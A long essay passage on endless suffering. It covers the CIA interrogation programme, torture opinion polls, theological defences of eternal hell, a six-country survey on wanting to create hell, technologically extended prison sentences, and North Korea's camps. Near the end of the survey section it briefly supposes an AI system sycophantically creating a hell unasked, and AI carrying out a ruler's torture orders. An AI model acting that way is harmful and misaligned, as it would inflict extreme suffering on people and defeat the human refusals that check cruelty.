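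The United States ratified the Convention in 1994. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons after the attacks of September 2001 and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them. Interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 183 times. The committee found that at least 26 of the prisoners did not meet the agency's own standard for detention, and that the techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence. The CIA disputed the finding about effectiveness.

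Some of what prisoners said was false. Casey-Maslen describes the case of Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom the Americans sent to Egypt. Interrogators there shut him in a tiny box for seventeen hours and beat him, and he then invented a story linking Iraq to al-Qaeda. American officials used that story to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. President Obama ended the CIA programme in 2009, but the Justice Department prosecuted none of the officials who had designed or approved it.

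### What the public thinks

In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked people in 16 countries whether it was acceptable to torture a captured enemy fighter to obtain important military information. Of those surveyed, 48% said no and 36% said yes. In its 1999 survey, 66% had said no and 28% yes, although the two surveys did not cover exactly the same countries.

In 2015, the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries whether their government could be justified in torturing suspected terrorists to get information about possible attacks. The median across countries was 40% yes and 50% no. In the United States, 58% said yes. But when Pew asked Americans in late 2016 whether torture was acceptable in any circumstances, 48% said it was and 49% said it never was. Anyone who accepts torturing suspected terrorists should also accept torture in some circumstances, so the mention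 of terrorism probably explains part of the difference.

Some people also support both the ban and exceptions to it. In a 2014 poll of 21 countries for Amnesty, 82% wanted clear laws against torture and 36% thought it could sometimes be justified to protect the public, so at least 18% agreed with both. Support for torture also doesn't simply rise with fear. Luban cites a newspaper poll from November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, in which only 32% of Americans favoured torturing terrorism suspects. These surveys are old, and few respondents will have thought much about who would do the torturing.

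### Torture without marks

The political scientist Darius Rejali argues in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that public monitoring changed how democracies torture. Where journalists, judges and campaigners could expose scars, police and soldiers turned to methods that leave few marks, such as electric shocks, near-drowning, forced standing and sleep deprivation. Authoritarian governments later adopted these methods as human rights groups began to monitor them too. Casey-Maslen quotes a French officer in Algeria whose rules for torturers were to keep children out of the room, to stop as soon as the prisoner talked and, above all, to leave no marks.

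Rejali's claim is hard to test, since torturers choose these methods to avoid leaving evidence. But British interrogators in Northern Ireland and American ones at Guantánamo used several of them. Fewer victims lose fingers or eyes, though victims also find it harder to prove what happened. An absolute ban may also have encouraged governments to evade it by relabeling torture, since a government that can't claim an exception has a strong motive to call its methods something else, as Bybee did.

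Early statistical studies suggested that the Convention had achieved little. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway found in 2002 that countries that had joined it did not have better records on torture than those that hadn't. Christopher Fariss, a political scientist, argued in 2014 that monitors had become stricter over the years, so the same conduct received a worse rating than it once would have. After correcting for this, he found that respect for human rights had improved since the early 1980s and that countries that joined the Convention tended to have better records. Joining may not have caused those better records, since governments that already intended to stop torturing may have been more likely to join.

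The Convention has had clearer effects on a few individuals. It obliges governments to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory. Britain's highest court relied on it in 1999 when it ruled that Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, had no immunity from extradition for torture. The British government later sent him home on health grounds. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Senegal had to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, who had ruled Chad in the 1980s. A special court in Senegal sentenced Habré to life in prison in 2016.

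For ordinary prisoners, small routines seem to matter more. In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley examined a thirty-year period in 16 countries and found that changes in the law did little unless police practice also changed. Torture fell most where officers told a relative about an arrest, let the prisoner see a lawyer and a doctor, and held nobody in secret. Prosecuting torturers also helped. A distant settlement could adopt these routines, but if its government refused, news of an arrest might take years to reach anyone outside who could object.

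## Hell: endless punishment in doctrine and in opinion surveys

Theologians were arguing about whether God could justly torture people for ever long before governments agreed to ban torture. Theirs is the oldest worked-out debate about endless suffering. It is relevant even to readers who expect no afterlife, because anyone who wanted to make others suffer indefinitely would need a justification, and most of the available ones come up in this debate.

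In a lecture on the philosophy of religion, Spiegel (2024) calls the traditional Christian view "eternal conscious torment" and says that the great majority of Christian theologians and philosophers since Augustine have held it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell*, Christians have mostly thought of hell as a punishment. The Quran warns that God will replace the skin of unbelievers whenever fire burns it away, so that they keep feeling the pain. In Buddhist and Hindu scriptures, people leave hell once they have used up their bad karma. By one early Buddhist account, a term in a certain hell lasts longer than it would take to empty a cartload of sesame seeds by removing one seed every hundred years, which probably comes to billions of years.

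### Finite wrongs and infinite punishment

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that his colleagues, who usually asked why God allows so much suffering, should be more disturbed by the suffering that Christians believe God inflicts. In a letter of July 2000, published in Loewer and Schaffer's *A Companion to David Lewis* (2015), he called it "monstrously unjust" to punish insubordination with eternal torment, because the punishment would be entirely disproportionate to the crime. He died in 2001, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher turned Lewis's outline into the essay *Divine evil*.

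The objection rests on few assumptions. People live for a limited time and do limited harm, which deserves at most limited suffering. Suppose a dictator has ten million people killed, and a very severe judge decides that he should suffer for a thousand years for each of them. His sentence would last ten billion years, but an eternal hell would continue to punish him forever after that. Because the punishment never ends, a single damned person would eventually suffer more than all the humans and animals that have lived so far, so even a hell with one inmate would contain astronomical suffering.

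Endless pain can add up to a finite total if it fades quickly enough. If it halves every century, for example, the total is only twice the first century's pain, because 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. A defender of hell could therefore argue that its punishment is both endless and proportionate. But few believers have described a hell like this. Augustine was willing to let people suppose that the damned get occasional relief, but pain that stopped every other day would still add up without limit.

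### The dignity of the one offended

Another reply is that human wrongs are not finite. In *Why God Became Man* (about 1098), Anselm of Canterbury asks his pupil Boso to imagine standing before God when someone tells him to look in a certain direction and God forbids it. Boso agrees that he shouldn't look, even to save the whole world from perishing. Anselm concludes that the smallest sin outweighs everything God has created. He wanted to explain why only Christ could make amends for sin, but later writers used the same idea to defend hell.

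The American preacher Jonathan Edwards did so in a sermon of the 1730s, *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners*. He argued that the more someone deserves our love, honour and obedience, the worse it is to withhold them. God deserves them infinitely, so withholding them from him is infinitely bad and merits infinite punishment.

Even if God's worth is infinite, it doesn't follow that every slight against him is infinitely serious, just as a fingerprint on a priceless painting doesn't destroy all of the painting's value. The argument has some support, since most people think it worse to kill a human than to kill a chicken. But a human usually has more to lose, and a God who cannot be hurt loses nothing. Old law codes also set a higher penalty for injuring a nobleman than for injuring a peasant, and hardly anyone now thinks that was just.

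The argument also makes it hard to distinguish between sinners, because gossip and genocide both offend God. Edwards could say the murderer burns hotter than the gossip, but the gossip, punished forever, would still suffer more in total than the dictator punished for ten billion years. Blame also normally depends on what the offender understood. A toddler who hits a king has not committed treason, and if God's worth is infinite, no human has ever fully grasped what it means to offend him.

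Human punishers can't claim infinite worth for themselves, but they can still use this defence by claiming to act on God's behalf. In 1199 Pope Innocent III compared heresy to treason and argued that offending God's majesty is far worse than offending an earthly ruler's. He concluded that heretics should lose their property as traitors did, and later courts went further and burned them.

### Sinning without end

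Gottfried Leibniz and others suggested that the damned stay in hell because they go on sinning there. On this view, no single sin has to deserve endless punishment, because the damned receive a finite sentence for their sins on Earth and further finite sentences for the sins they commit in hell.

If people in hell earn further punishment by sinning there, whether their punishment ever ends depends on how fast they earn it. Suppose someone arrives with a thousand years to serve, and his offences in hell add six months for each year served. He would be released after two thousand years. He stays forever only if he earns at least another year for each year he serves, and it is hard to think of offences that a person in constant agony could commit at that rate. Presumably he would curse God, but most people would think it horribly unjust for a prison to torture its inmates and extend their sentences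 whenever they swore at the guards, because the guards would be provoking the offences they punished.

The reply also depends on whether the damned can stop sinning. If they can't, it is unclear why they deserve punishment for continuing, and if they can, some presumably will. Anyone who gives this reply also accepts Lewis's main point, that nothing anyone does in an earthly life could deserve endless torment.

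### Choosing to stay

Many modern Christians say that God does not send anyone to hell. In their view, the damned choose to live apart from God, and hell is what that life is like. In *The Problem of Pain* (1940), the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis suggested that the damned keep the doors of hell locked from the inside. This defence appeals to consent. If it worked, it wouldn't matter whether hell was a proportionate punishment, because nobody would be punishing anyone.

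David Lewis gave several answers in the same letter, which Loewer and Schaffer print. He described himself as a contented atheist and said he could testify that being alienated from God was nothing like torment. If alienation is going to become so horrible later, he asked, why doesn't God keep people out of it? The usual answer is that God respects their freedom, but Lewis doubted that this kind of freedom was worth so much. He also thought that God could do far more "gentle urging and luring" without taking that freedom away.

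Consent also has to be informed. It's hard to imagine someone who fully understood eternal misery and still preferred it, and someone who misunderstood it hasn't agreed to it. People can knowingly make themselves miserable without wanting the misery. A man who loses his family because he won't apologise wants to keep his pride, and an alcoholic who drinks himself to death wants a drink. We don't usually think the alcoholic's friends should stop trying to help him just because he chose to drink.

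A single decision also cannot bind a person for ever. Someone who agreed to hell at forty might want to leave after a million years, when the person who agreed would be a very distant memory. Some philosophers therefore hold that people in hell can always leave. This makes their consent much more convincing, but it also makes it doubtful that anyone would stay for ever. If a damned person had even a one-in-a-million chance of repenting in any given century, the chance of holding out for ten million centuries would be about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of holding out for ever would be zero.

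A defender can avoid this result by supposing that people become less likely to repent over time. If the chance of repenting is one in ten in the first century and halves in each century after that, about 81% of the damned never repent. But then their own past choices have gradually destroyed their ability to choose differently. As with addiction, it is debatable whether that still counts as consent.

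Some critics would object to hell even if everyone in it deserved to be there. *The Justice and Goodness of Hell* (2011), a reply to David Lewis based on Thomas Aquinas, separates the complaint that hell is unjust from the complaint that God does something monstrous by creating people who could justly end up there. The philosopher Laura Ekstrom makes a version of the second complaint. According to Rooney, who is replying to her, she argues that the evil of eternal punishment would outweigh any good free will could bring, and that permitting it would make God morally complicit. Her argument resembles O'Brien's objection to seeding other planets with life.

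### Hells that end

Annihilationists believe that God destroys the wicked instead of tormenting them for ever. They cite a verse in Matthew's gospel about a God who can destroy both soul and body in hell. Their opponents cite a later verse in the same gospel that mentions eternal punishment alongside eternal life. Annihilationists reply that irreversible destruction is an eternal punishment. John Stott, one of the most influential evangelical clergymen of the twentieth century, tentatively took their side in 1988.

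Annihilation is a much more proportionate punishment than endless suffering, because any suffering before the end can be as brief as the offence requires. Destruction still seems harsh for a petty thief, and it deprives him of an eternity of happiness if he would otherwise have gone to heaven, but losing happiness is different from being in pain. The disagreement between annihilationists and traditionalists is a bit like the comparison between extinction and an s-risk, and even someone who dreads extinction might well prefer it to an s-risk.

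Universalists believe that God eventually saves everyone. Origen and Gregory of Nyssa held versions of this view in the early church, although a council in 553 condemned ideas associated with Origen. In the fourteenth century, the Muslim scholars Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim argued that the fires of hell would one day go out, but most Muslim theologians disagreed.

David Lewis was not satisfied with universalism either. He suspected that its supporters thought everyone would be saved because everyone would eventually give in. If so, God would still be disposed to torment anyone who held out, even though he never had to, and submission under that threat would be worth no more than Greta's in *Black Mirror*. This objection is fair against some universalists, but others think that God never had any such disposition, and that hell is a painful, temporary correction for the sinner's own good.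 That is closer to a doctor treating a patient who can't consent, though it could still be disproportionate if a gentler method would work.

Spiegel complains that Lewis is inconsistent, because Lewis objects to hell but also thinks it unjust for virtuous and vicious people to share the same fate. I don't think these views conflict. One can want a murderer to be worse off than his victim for a while without wanting that to last forever. *Divine evil* also sketches a kinder afterlife, in which people discover who they are and everyone finds a suitable place, which for atheist philosophers might be a brilliant seminar that never ends.

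### Who believes in hell

According to the encyclopedia article *Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of*, belief in heaven and hell has declined in Europe and North America since the beginning of the modern era, and hell in particular has lost credibility because many people find it morally implausible. Belief in hell is still fairly common in the United States. In the Pew Research Center's 2023 and 2024 survey of American religion, 55% of adults believed in hell and 67% in heaven. In Pew's 2014 survey, 82% of evangelical Protestants and 27% of people with no religious affiliation believed in hell.

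People can believe in hell without wanting it to exist. A believer may be terrified for her atheist brother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* gives a more sympathetic motive for believing in an afterlife. If someone rapes and murders a young girl and that is the end of her story, it seems that no just and loving God with supreme power could exist. But the girl needs compensation, which she could have in heaven without anyone tormenting her murderer.

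Many people want the murderer to suffer anyway. The psychologist Kevin Carlsmith found in 2006 that people deciding on a punishment mostly asked about the seriousness of the crime before asking anything that would help them deter or prevent other crimes. Even people who reject retributivism on reflection can have retributive feelings. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who doesn't believe in free will, opens his book *Behave* (2017) with his own fantasy of torturing Hitler, which he says he would never want to carry out. But ordinary retributive feelings have limits. Most people who want a burglar imprisoned also want him eventually released.

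### A survey in six countries

To find out how many people reject those limits, David Althaus, who helped to define s-risks in 2016, surveyed 3,082 adults with several colleagues. The respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale:

- If hell "didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", in order to punish all evil people with extreme suffering for ever.
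- "We should have a system in the world" that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain for ever.
- The respondent would create such a system if he or she could.

Because agreement alone might mean little, Althaus and his colleagues also asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, with eleven options running from "Not at all" through minutes, hours and millions of years to "Forever". They then asked, "Of all the people in the world, what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever?", which respondents answered on a slider from 0% to 100%. The researchers counted someone as a consistent supporter of a statement only if they agreed with it, chose "Forever" and put the slider at 1% or more.

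They also excluded nearly two-thirds of the sample, leaving 1,084 people. Respondents had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered honestly, and give a plausible age. An earlier question had asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and the researchers dropped anyone whose answers to the two questions added up to more than 110%.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
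|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the 1,084 respondents said that at least 1% of people deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. One percent of the world's population is over 80 million people, far more than any plausible count of the murderers and torturers alive today.

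People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on a questionnaire measuring sadism, with a correlation of 0.25. Correlations with several items measuring ideological fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37, the highest being with the view that society should always follow the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree. These correlations are modest. Differences in sadism account for only about 6% of the differences in enthusiasm for hell, so many of the people who would create it are not especially sadistic.

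### How far to trust the answers

The extra conditions made a big difference. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% also thought that at least 1% of people deserved it. About four in five of the Pakistanis who agreed gave another answer that didn't fit with the statement. Some may have thought of hell as a deterrent, which has to be frightening but doesn't need to have anyone in it. Others, reading quickly for pay, may have taken the question as a chance to condemn evil people. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample had met the inclusion criteria.

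Comparisons between countries are especially unreliable. Professional translators worked on the questionnaire, but "deserve" and "evil" may be stronger or weaker words in Chinese, Turkish or Arabic. The researchers also recruited their British and American respondents through one website and most of the others through another, and the choice of website can greatly affect who responds. Among Americans, 39% of those from the first site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those from the second. If the 1,084 respondents had been split evenly among the six countries, each country would have had about 180, and a result of 20% in one country would have had a margin of error of about six percentage points.

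The Chinese results led to a public dispute in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an online discussion of whether AI leadership by China's Communist Party or by the United States would be worse. In October 2025, the commenter Wei Dai pointed out that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West. Althaus replied in February 2026 that 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed statements like those in the survey, compared with 10–14% of Americans, even though most people in China are atheists or agnostics.

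Wei Dai then found a table in the published data that seemed to show a quarter of Chinese respondents condemning at least 58% of humanity to eternal pain. He thought this so crazy that there had to be another explanation, such as people answering at random. Althaus explained that the table included almost everyone, even those who had failed the attention checks. After the exclusions, a quarter of Chinese respondents condemned at least 10% of humanity, which is still very high. Wei Dai replied that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, those who passed the checks might be less reliable too.

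Clare Harris, who analysed the data, defended the main results in the same discussion. She said that people clicking at random would be very unlikely to count as consistent supporters, and that the percentages hardly changed when she included everyone who had failed the attention checks. She is right about random clicking, since only about 4% of people who picked answers blindly would qualify. They would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing that we should create hell and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", and they would almost certainly put the slider at 1% or more. But careless people often have habits, such as agreeing with everything or choosing the last option, which was "Forever", and the checks may not have caught all of them.

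I trust the survey to show little more than that a minority in each of these countries says it favours endless torment. Even 5% would be a lot of people. It would help to know how firmly they hold the view. Another participant in the discussion suggested follow-up conversations that gently challenge these respondents, but as far as I know nobody has done this.

### From opinion to action

Althaus and his colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no serious theologian has advocated building a hell. In Christianity and Islam, only God may condemn people to hell, and most believers would consider it blasphemy for humans to try to imitate this. Aquinas did write that the blessed in heaven will see the sufferings of the damned and rejoice, but he explained that they will rejoice in God's justice and not in the pain itself.

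Althaus and his colleagues worry about people who misread their religion or use it as an excuse for cruelty. Believers have sometimes tried to make prophecies come true. The Islamic State, for example, fought hard for Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy placed a final battle there. Someone with enough power might decide that scripture describes a hell and that creating it is a sacred duty. The researchers also imagine an AI system so sycophantic that it creates the heaven and hell a believer expects without being asked. This is very speculative, and it assumes machines far more capable than any that exist and victims who can suffer inside them.

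A secular version needs no scripture. Twentieth-century regimes tortured people they called traitors and counter-revolutionaries, often with more cruelty than interrogation or deterrence could explain, and a future regime of that kind might want the punishment to go on indefinitely. (The section on North Korea discusses how such a regime could last.)

Most survey respondents who said they would create a system of endless pain will never have the power to do so, and many would probably refuse if they had to watch. A ruler who wants to torture people today needs guards, doctors and engineers, any of whom might object or reveal it. Althaus and his colleagues fear that advanced AI could remove that safeguard by carrying out a ruler's orders without their help.

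## The thousand-year prison sentence

Even without a dictator or a religious fanatic, a government could prolong suffering through its ordinary courts if technology kept prisoners alive for longer or changed how they experienced time.

In August 2013 an English judge gave life sentences to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old boy they had starved, beaten and held under water before he died. They had to serve at least thirty years before they could seek parole. The same day, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called this punishment "almost laughably inadequate" in *Enhanced punishment*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, and described four technologies that might make such sentences more severe.

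Some newspapers then reported that she was leading a team of scientists who were developing these methods. She replied in *The future of punishment* that she did not endorse any of them. She wanted people to debate them before governments adopted them without thinking, and she admitted that her first post had been more emotional than her usual work.

She explained in *More cyborg justice* that she was interested in a problem for retributivists. They think a punishment should match the offence, but the law forbids inhumane punishments. Anyone would choose thirty years in prison over Daniel's fate. The worst offenders therefore seem to get less than they deserve, and a retributivist has a reason to welcome anything that makes prison harsher without making it inhumane.

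### Four technologies

If doctors learned to stop ageing, a life sentence could last several hundred years. The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* puts the cost of a British prisoner at more than £30,000 a year, so a thousand-year sentence would cost at least £30 million.

Uploading might be far cheaper. It means scanning a person's brain and running a working copy on a computer, perhaps much faster than the original. At a million times normal speed, a thousand years (about 8,766,000 hours) would pass in 8.8 hours. Roache, following Bostrom, gave the figure as eight and a half. If the person supervising the computer took a ten-minute break, the prisoner would wait nineteen years, and the sentence would be over long before an appeal court could meet.

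Running minds faster would also increase the possible scale of imprisonment. The world has over eleven million prisoners, and imprisoning them all for a thousand years each would total about 11 billion years. That is about 0.3% of all the years humans have lived so far, if 117 billion people have lived for thirty years on average. But one computer running one prisoner at a million times normal speed would produce a million years of imprisonment every year. Between three and four million such computers could produce as many years of experience in one year as all humans have lived so far. The section on minds run on computers covers whether anyone could build them and whether anything inside them would suffer.

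Roache also considered changing how prisoners perceive time, which seems to pass more slowly for people who are frightened, meditating or taking some psychoactive drugs. In an interview that Gizmodo Australia reprinted in part, she imagined a pill that made people feel they were serving a thousand years. But a brain cell can fire only a few hundred times a second, so no pill could fit a thousand years of thoughts into one night. Such a pill could give the prisoner a false and perhaps terrifying impression of how long he had been there, but that would involve much less suffering than living through a thousand years.

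Finally, robots could replace prison officers. Roache thought concern for staff keeps prisons milder, because officers are safer when prisoners are reasonably content. A commenter, David Wallace, doubted this, since many prisons with human staff have been extremely cruel. Even if he is right, robots would replace people who might object to an order, which is what worries Althaus and his colleagues.

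### Objections to harsher punishment

Wallace's main objection was that nobody needs new technology to make prisoners suffer more. Whips, racks and starvation diets are cheap and available. Britain doesn't use them because most people there think the state should not inflict that much suffering on anyone, including those who have inflicted it on others. Britain has therefore already rejected the idea that a criminal must suffer as much as his victim did. Roache answered that some punishments might be harsher than the harshest sentences now in use without being inhumane, and that technology might offer ways to impose them.

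Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, doubted that there was much room. Most prisoners facing execution seek life imprisonment instead, and few of those serving life kill themselves, although Daniel's mother did. Prisoners might therefore welcome extra centuries of life. To ensure that the added time was a punishment, the state would have to make prisoners miserable, which Schaefer thought would amount to psychological torture. The Convention against Torture might not prohibit this, because it has an exception for lawful sanctions.

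Luke Davies made a similar objection in Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*. If a drug made a prisoner think much faster than the world around him moved, he would be alone with his thoughts for most of the sentence, as Greta is in *Black Mirror*. A simulated prison could run at the same speed as the prisoner's mind, but Davies expected a thousand years of simulated hard labour to do severe psychological damage too. Anders Sandberg, who was working with Roache on a paper about punishment, thought such a life might still be worth living, because people adapt to bad conditions better than we expect. Davies agreed that the question was empirical, but there is no evidence because nobody has spent even a hundred years in prison.

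The upload might also be the wrong person. Roache pointed out that scanning an offender's brain might transfer him to the computer, kill him, or merely copy him. If it only made a copy, the murderer would be dead or still in his cell, and the punishment would fall on a new mind that remembered a murder it had not committed, which would violate proportionality. Roache doubted that philosophers would ever settle the question well enough to make uploading a workable punishment, but a vindictive government might use it anyway.

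Sandberg also doubted that judges could set a punishment so precisely. The same cell may be unbearable for one prisoner but tolerable for another, and later events can change how bad a sentence is. Banning someone from the internet was a minor restriction in the 1990s, but it now cuts a person off from much of ordinary life. Some courts already impose terms that nobody could serve, such as the 30,000 years that Charles Scott Robinson received in Oklahoma in 1994. If life extension became routine, people with sentences like his might serve them in full.

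A prison could avoid this by withholding the treatment, but a later post on Practical Ethics discusses whether that would be like denying a prisoner medical care. The consent principle suggests offering the treatment without forcing it on anyone. A competent adult may refuse medicine even if that shortens her life, and a prisoner who could refuse life extension would know that her sentence must end. An uploaded prisoner would not have this protection unless someone gave her a way to switch herself off.

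### Years in prison or a share of life

Even if nobody wanted harsher punishments, longer lives could lead to longer prison terms. According to Gizmodo's *What will jail terms be like when humans can live for centuries?*, Haigh and Bagaric argued in *Immortality and Sentencing Law* (2002) that time is worth less to people who have more of it, so courts would have to impose longer terms to punish them equally. By this reasoning, an offence that carries a ten-year sentence when people live to 80 should carry fifteen years when they live to 120.

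Applied to a thirty-year sentence, their rule has these results:

| Lifespan | Thirty years as a share of life | Term that takes the same share as thirty years out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 37.5% | 30 years |
| 1,000 years | 3% | 375 years |
| Unlimited | 0% | No finite term is long enough |

A court that insisted on taking 37.5% of an offender's life would have to lock up someone who could otherwise live forever for three days out of every eight, forever. This is absurd, and a 375-year sentence for someone who would live a thousand years isn't much better. Courts don't scale sentences to life expectancy now, either. Women live several years longer than men in most countries, and hardly anyone thinks they should serve longer sentences for that reason.

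The argument is still partly right. Prison makes people's days unpleasant and also makes them miss out on life outside. A year in a cell contains just as many unpleasant days for someone who will live to 1,000. But a man who leaves prison at 60 with 940 years ahead of him can still learn a profession, raise children or make peace with his brother. Thirty years would probably be a milder punishment for him than for someone with a normal lifespan, though nowhere near twelve times milder.

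Haber (2016), in *The meaning of life in criminal law*, compares rising life expectancy to inflation, which makes a fixed fine less severe over time. A fixed prison term also becomes somewhat less severe as lives lengthen, but life without parole becomes harsher. A 30-year-old sentenced to life without parole now loses about fifty years, but would lose 970 if people lived to 1,000.

The victims of murder would lose more as well. Bagaric (2026) defended a 25-year minimum sentence for murder in a submission to the parliament of Australia's Northern Territory, arguing that murder always does at least as much harm as 25 years in prison. A 40-year-old who is murdered today loses about 40 years of life, but would lose 960 if people lived to 1,000. This is a reason to punish murder more severely in such a world, but not to lengthen sentences for burglary.

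Very long terms also weaken the link between the prisoner and the crime. The Prindle Institute's *Aging and Blaming in the Criminal Justice System* mentions John Franzese, who left an American prison at 100 after receiving a fifty-year sentence for bank robbery. An old man may have little in common with the person who committed the offence, and after several centuries the difference could be much greater. Roache noted that centuries might be long enough to reform psychopathic killers whom nobody can reform now, but asked whether it would be fair to hold someone for hundreds of years on the off chance that this would work.

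### Life sentences without a review

European judges have already had to decide whether a prisoner may lose all hope of release. In England and Wales, a judge can impose a "whole life order", which rules out parole, for an exceptionally serious murder. (Roache overlooked these orders when she called the sentence in Daniel's case the most severe available.) A government minister could release such prisoners, but official policy restricted this to those who were dying or severely incapacitated.

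In *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom*, three murderers complained that they had no hope of release. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour by 16 votes to 1. The court's press release, *Whole life orders should include the possibility of review* (2013), stressed that the ruling did not give them any prospect of imminent release. A state could keep a dangerous prisoner locked up until he died, but the law had to provide a real chance of review and release. The judges noted strong international support for holding a review within 25 years, a period that an upload running a million times faster than normal would experience in thirteen minutes.

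The ruling angered many British politicians. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal held that the law was already adequate, because the minister had to use the release power in a way that respected human rights. The European judges accepted this in *Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom* (2017), which concerned a man who had stabbed three members of a family to death and raped the 18-year-old daughter. *Whole Life Sentences for Murder* (ObiterJ, 2017) gives the vote as 14 to 3. The legal scholar Pettigrew says the decision reversed *Vinter* although the law had not changed, at a time when British hostility to the court was growing. The principle survives, but whole life prisoners in England still have no fixed date for a review.

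The United States has no comparable rule for adults. *Aging Out of Criminal Justice* (2025), a chapter in a collection on law and longer lifespans, reports that more than 200,000 people there were serving life sentences in 2021, including "virtual life" terms of fifty years or more. The Sentencing Project, a campaign group, counted 194,803 in 2024, of whom 56,245 had no chance of parole. Joe Ligon spent 68 years in prison for taking part, at fifteen, in a robbery spree in which other teenagers stabbed two men to death.

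The American constitution bans "cruel and unusual" punishments. The Supreme Court has used this ban to restrict life without parole for children, but has seldom used it to protect adults from long sentences. In 1983 it struck down life without parole for a man whose latest crime was writing a bad cheque for $100. But in 1991 it upheld the same sentence for possessing cocaine, and in 2003 it upheld 25 years to life for a repeat offender who had stolen three golf clubs.

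### Punishments that no offence can justify

The judges in *Vinter* objected that a sentence with no chance of review is degrading, whatever the prisoner has done. They did not say that dying in prison was too severe a punishment for murder. Bronsther (2019) argues that such limits on punishment are separate from proportionality. A punishment could fit the crime and deter others as efficiently as possible, and still be one that no state may impose on a human being.

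Bronsther takes torture as his model. He argues that memory, imagination and choice let people build a life over time, with friendships, families and careers, rather than just enjoy one moment after another. Torture causes such panic that the victim can think only of making it stop, so she temporarily loses this ability. He considers a punishment too degrading if it treats this ability as absent or worthless. He ranks eternal torture as the most degrading punishment and suggests that very long imprisonment might also be too degrading.

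On this account, the length of a life could matter a great deal. Someone who lives a thousand years would still have plenty of time to build something after thirty years in prison, but a thousand years in a simulated cell might destroy their ability to do so. The account provides much less reason to protect a hen or any other animal that cannot plan a life, however badly it suffers.

It is also hard to say where the line should be. Sandberg asked why a state may not flog people when it may imprison them for decades, which changes their personalities and bodies. Davies answered that control over one's body is more basic than control over one's surroundings, but an upload has no body to protect. Roache suspected that much of what people mean by "humane" is "familiar". If she is right, the strangeness of a new punishment is little evidence that it is inhumane, and people should be less confident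 that locking someone up for most of his life is humane.

The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules, adopted in 2015, prohibit solitary confinement for more than fifteen days in a row, whatever the prisoner has done. They define solitary confinement as at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact. The rules are not binding, and some prisons ignore them. Albert Woodfox was released in 2016, having spent more than four decades in solitary confinement, mostly in Louisiana. An uploaded prisoner running a million times faster than her guards would pass the fifteen-day limit in 1.3 seconds of their time, unless she had company that ran at the same speed.

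## North Korea's prison camps and the prospect of permanent rule

Legal limits on punishment only help where governments obey their courts. North Korea sends people it accuses of serious political crimes to camps, usually for life and without a trial, and it has often sent their parents and children with them. These camps have lasted longer than Stalin's. One family has ruled the country since 1948, and some researchers fear that new technology could make this kind of rule permanent.

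### Inside the camps

In 2013 the United Nations appointed a commission under Michael Kirby, a retired Australian judge, to investigate human rights in North Korea. The government refused to let the commissioners in, so they heard more than 80 witnesses and experts in public and held over 240 confidential interviews. Their *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) estimated that four large camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners, or about one North Korean in 250. The commissioners found that officials deliberately starved, tortured, raped and executed prisoners, forced them to work, and used forced abortion and infanticide to stop them having children. They thought hundreds of thousands of prisoners had died over five decades. A UN text reproduced by TJWG, a human rights group in Seoul, puts the number at 400,000 or more.

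Under a principle of guilt by association, a man's offence could send three generations of his family to a camp. The commissioners thought this had become less common by 2014. The UN human rights office later interviewed 314 victims and witnesses and studied satellite images. Its report, *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), confirms that at least four camps still operate but gives no new estimate of how many people they hold. Most prisoners still stay for life, although the office heard of some shortened sentences and of some prisoners' children and grandchildren going free.

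Forced labour extends well beyond the camps. Ordinary prisoners pave roads, cut timber and make wigs and false eyelashes for export, and the government has put thousands of orphans and street children to work in coal mines and other dangerous places. Global Issues' *DPR Korea* (2024) quotes a witness who said that workers who missed their daily quota got a beating and less food. JusticeInfo's *UN says rights deteriorated in N.Korea in last decade* reports that the UN thinks some of this labour could amount to slavery.

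People who escape from North Korea are not a random sample, and very few come from the political camps. Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known former prisoner to testify to Kirby's commission, admitted in 2015 that parts of his story were wrong, including which camp some of the events took place in. But former guards and people who lived nearby also described the camps, and satellites have photographed them. The government denies that they exist, but acknowledges that it keeps people who commit "anti-State" offences apart from other prisoners. The number of prisoners is much less certain than the existence of the camps.

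None of the prisoners agreed to their treatment. Nor does staying in North Korea show that people accept its government, since border guards had orders during the pandemic to shoot anyone who tried to leave. Guilt by association also violates proportionality, because a dissident's grandchild has committed no offence. Officials use these punishments to frighten everyone else into obedience, but if keeping a government in power were enough to justify a harm, the proportionality test would permit anything a dictator thought necessary to stay in power.

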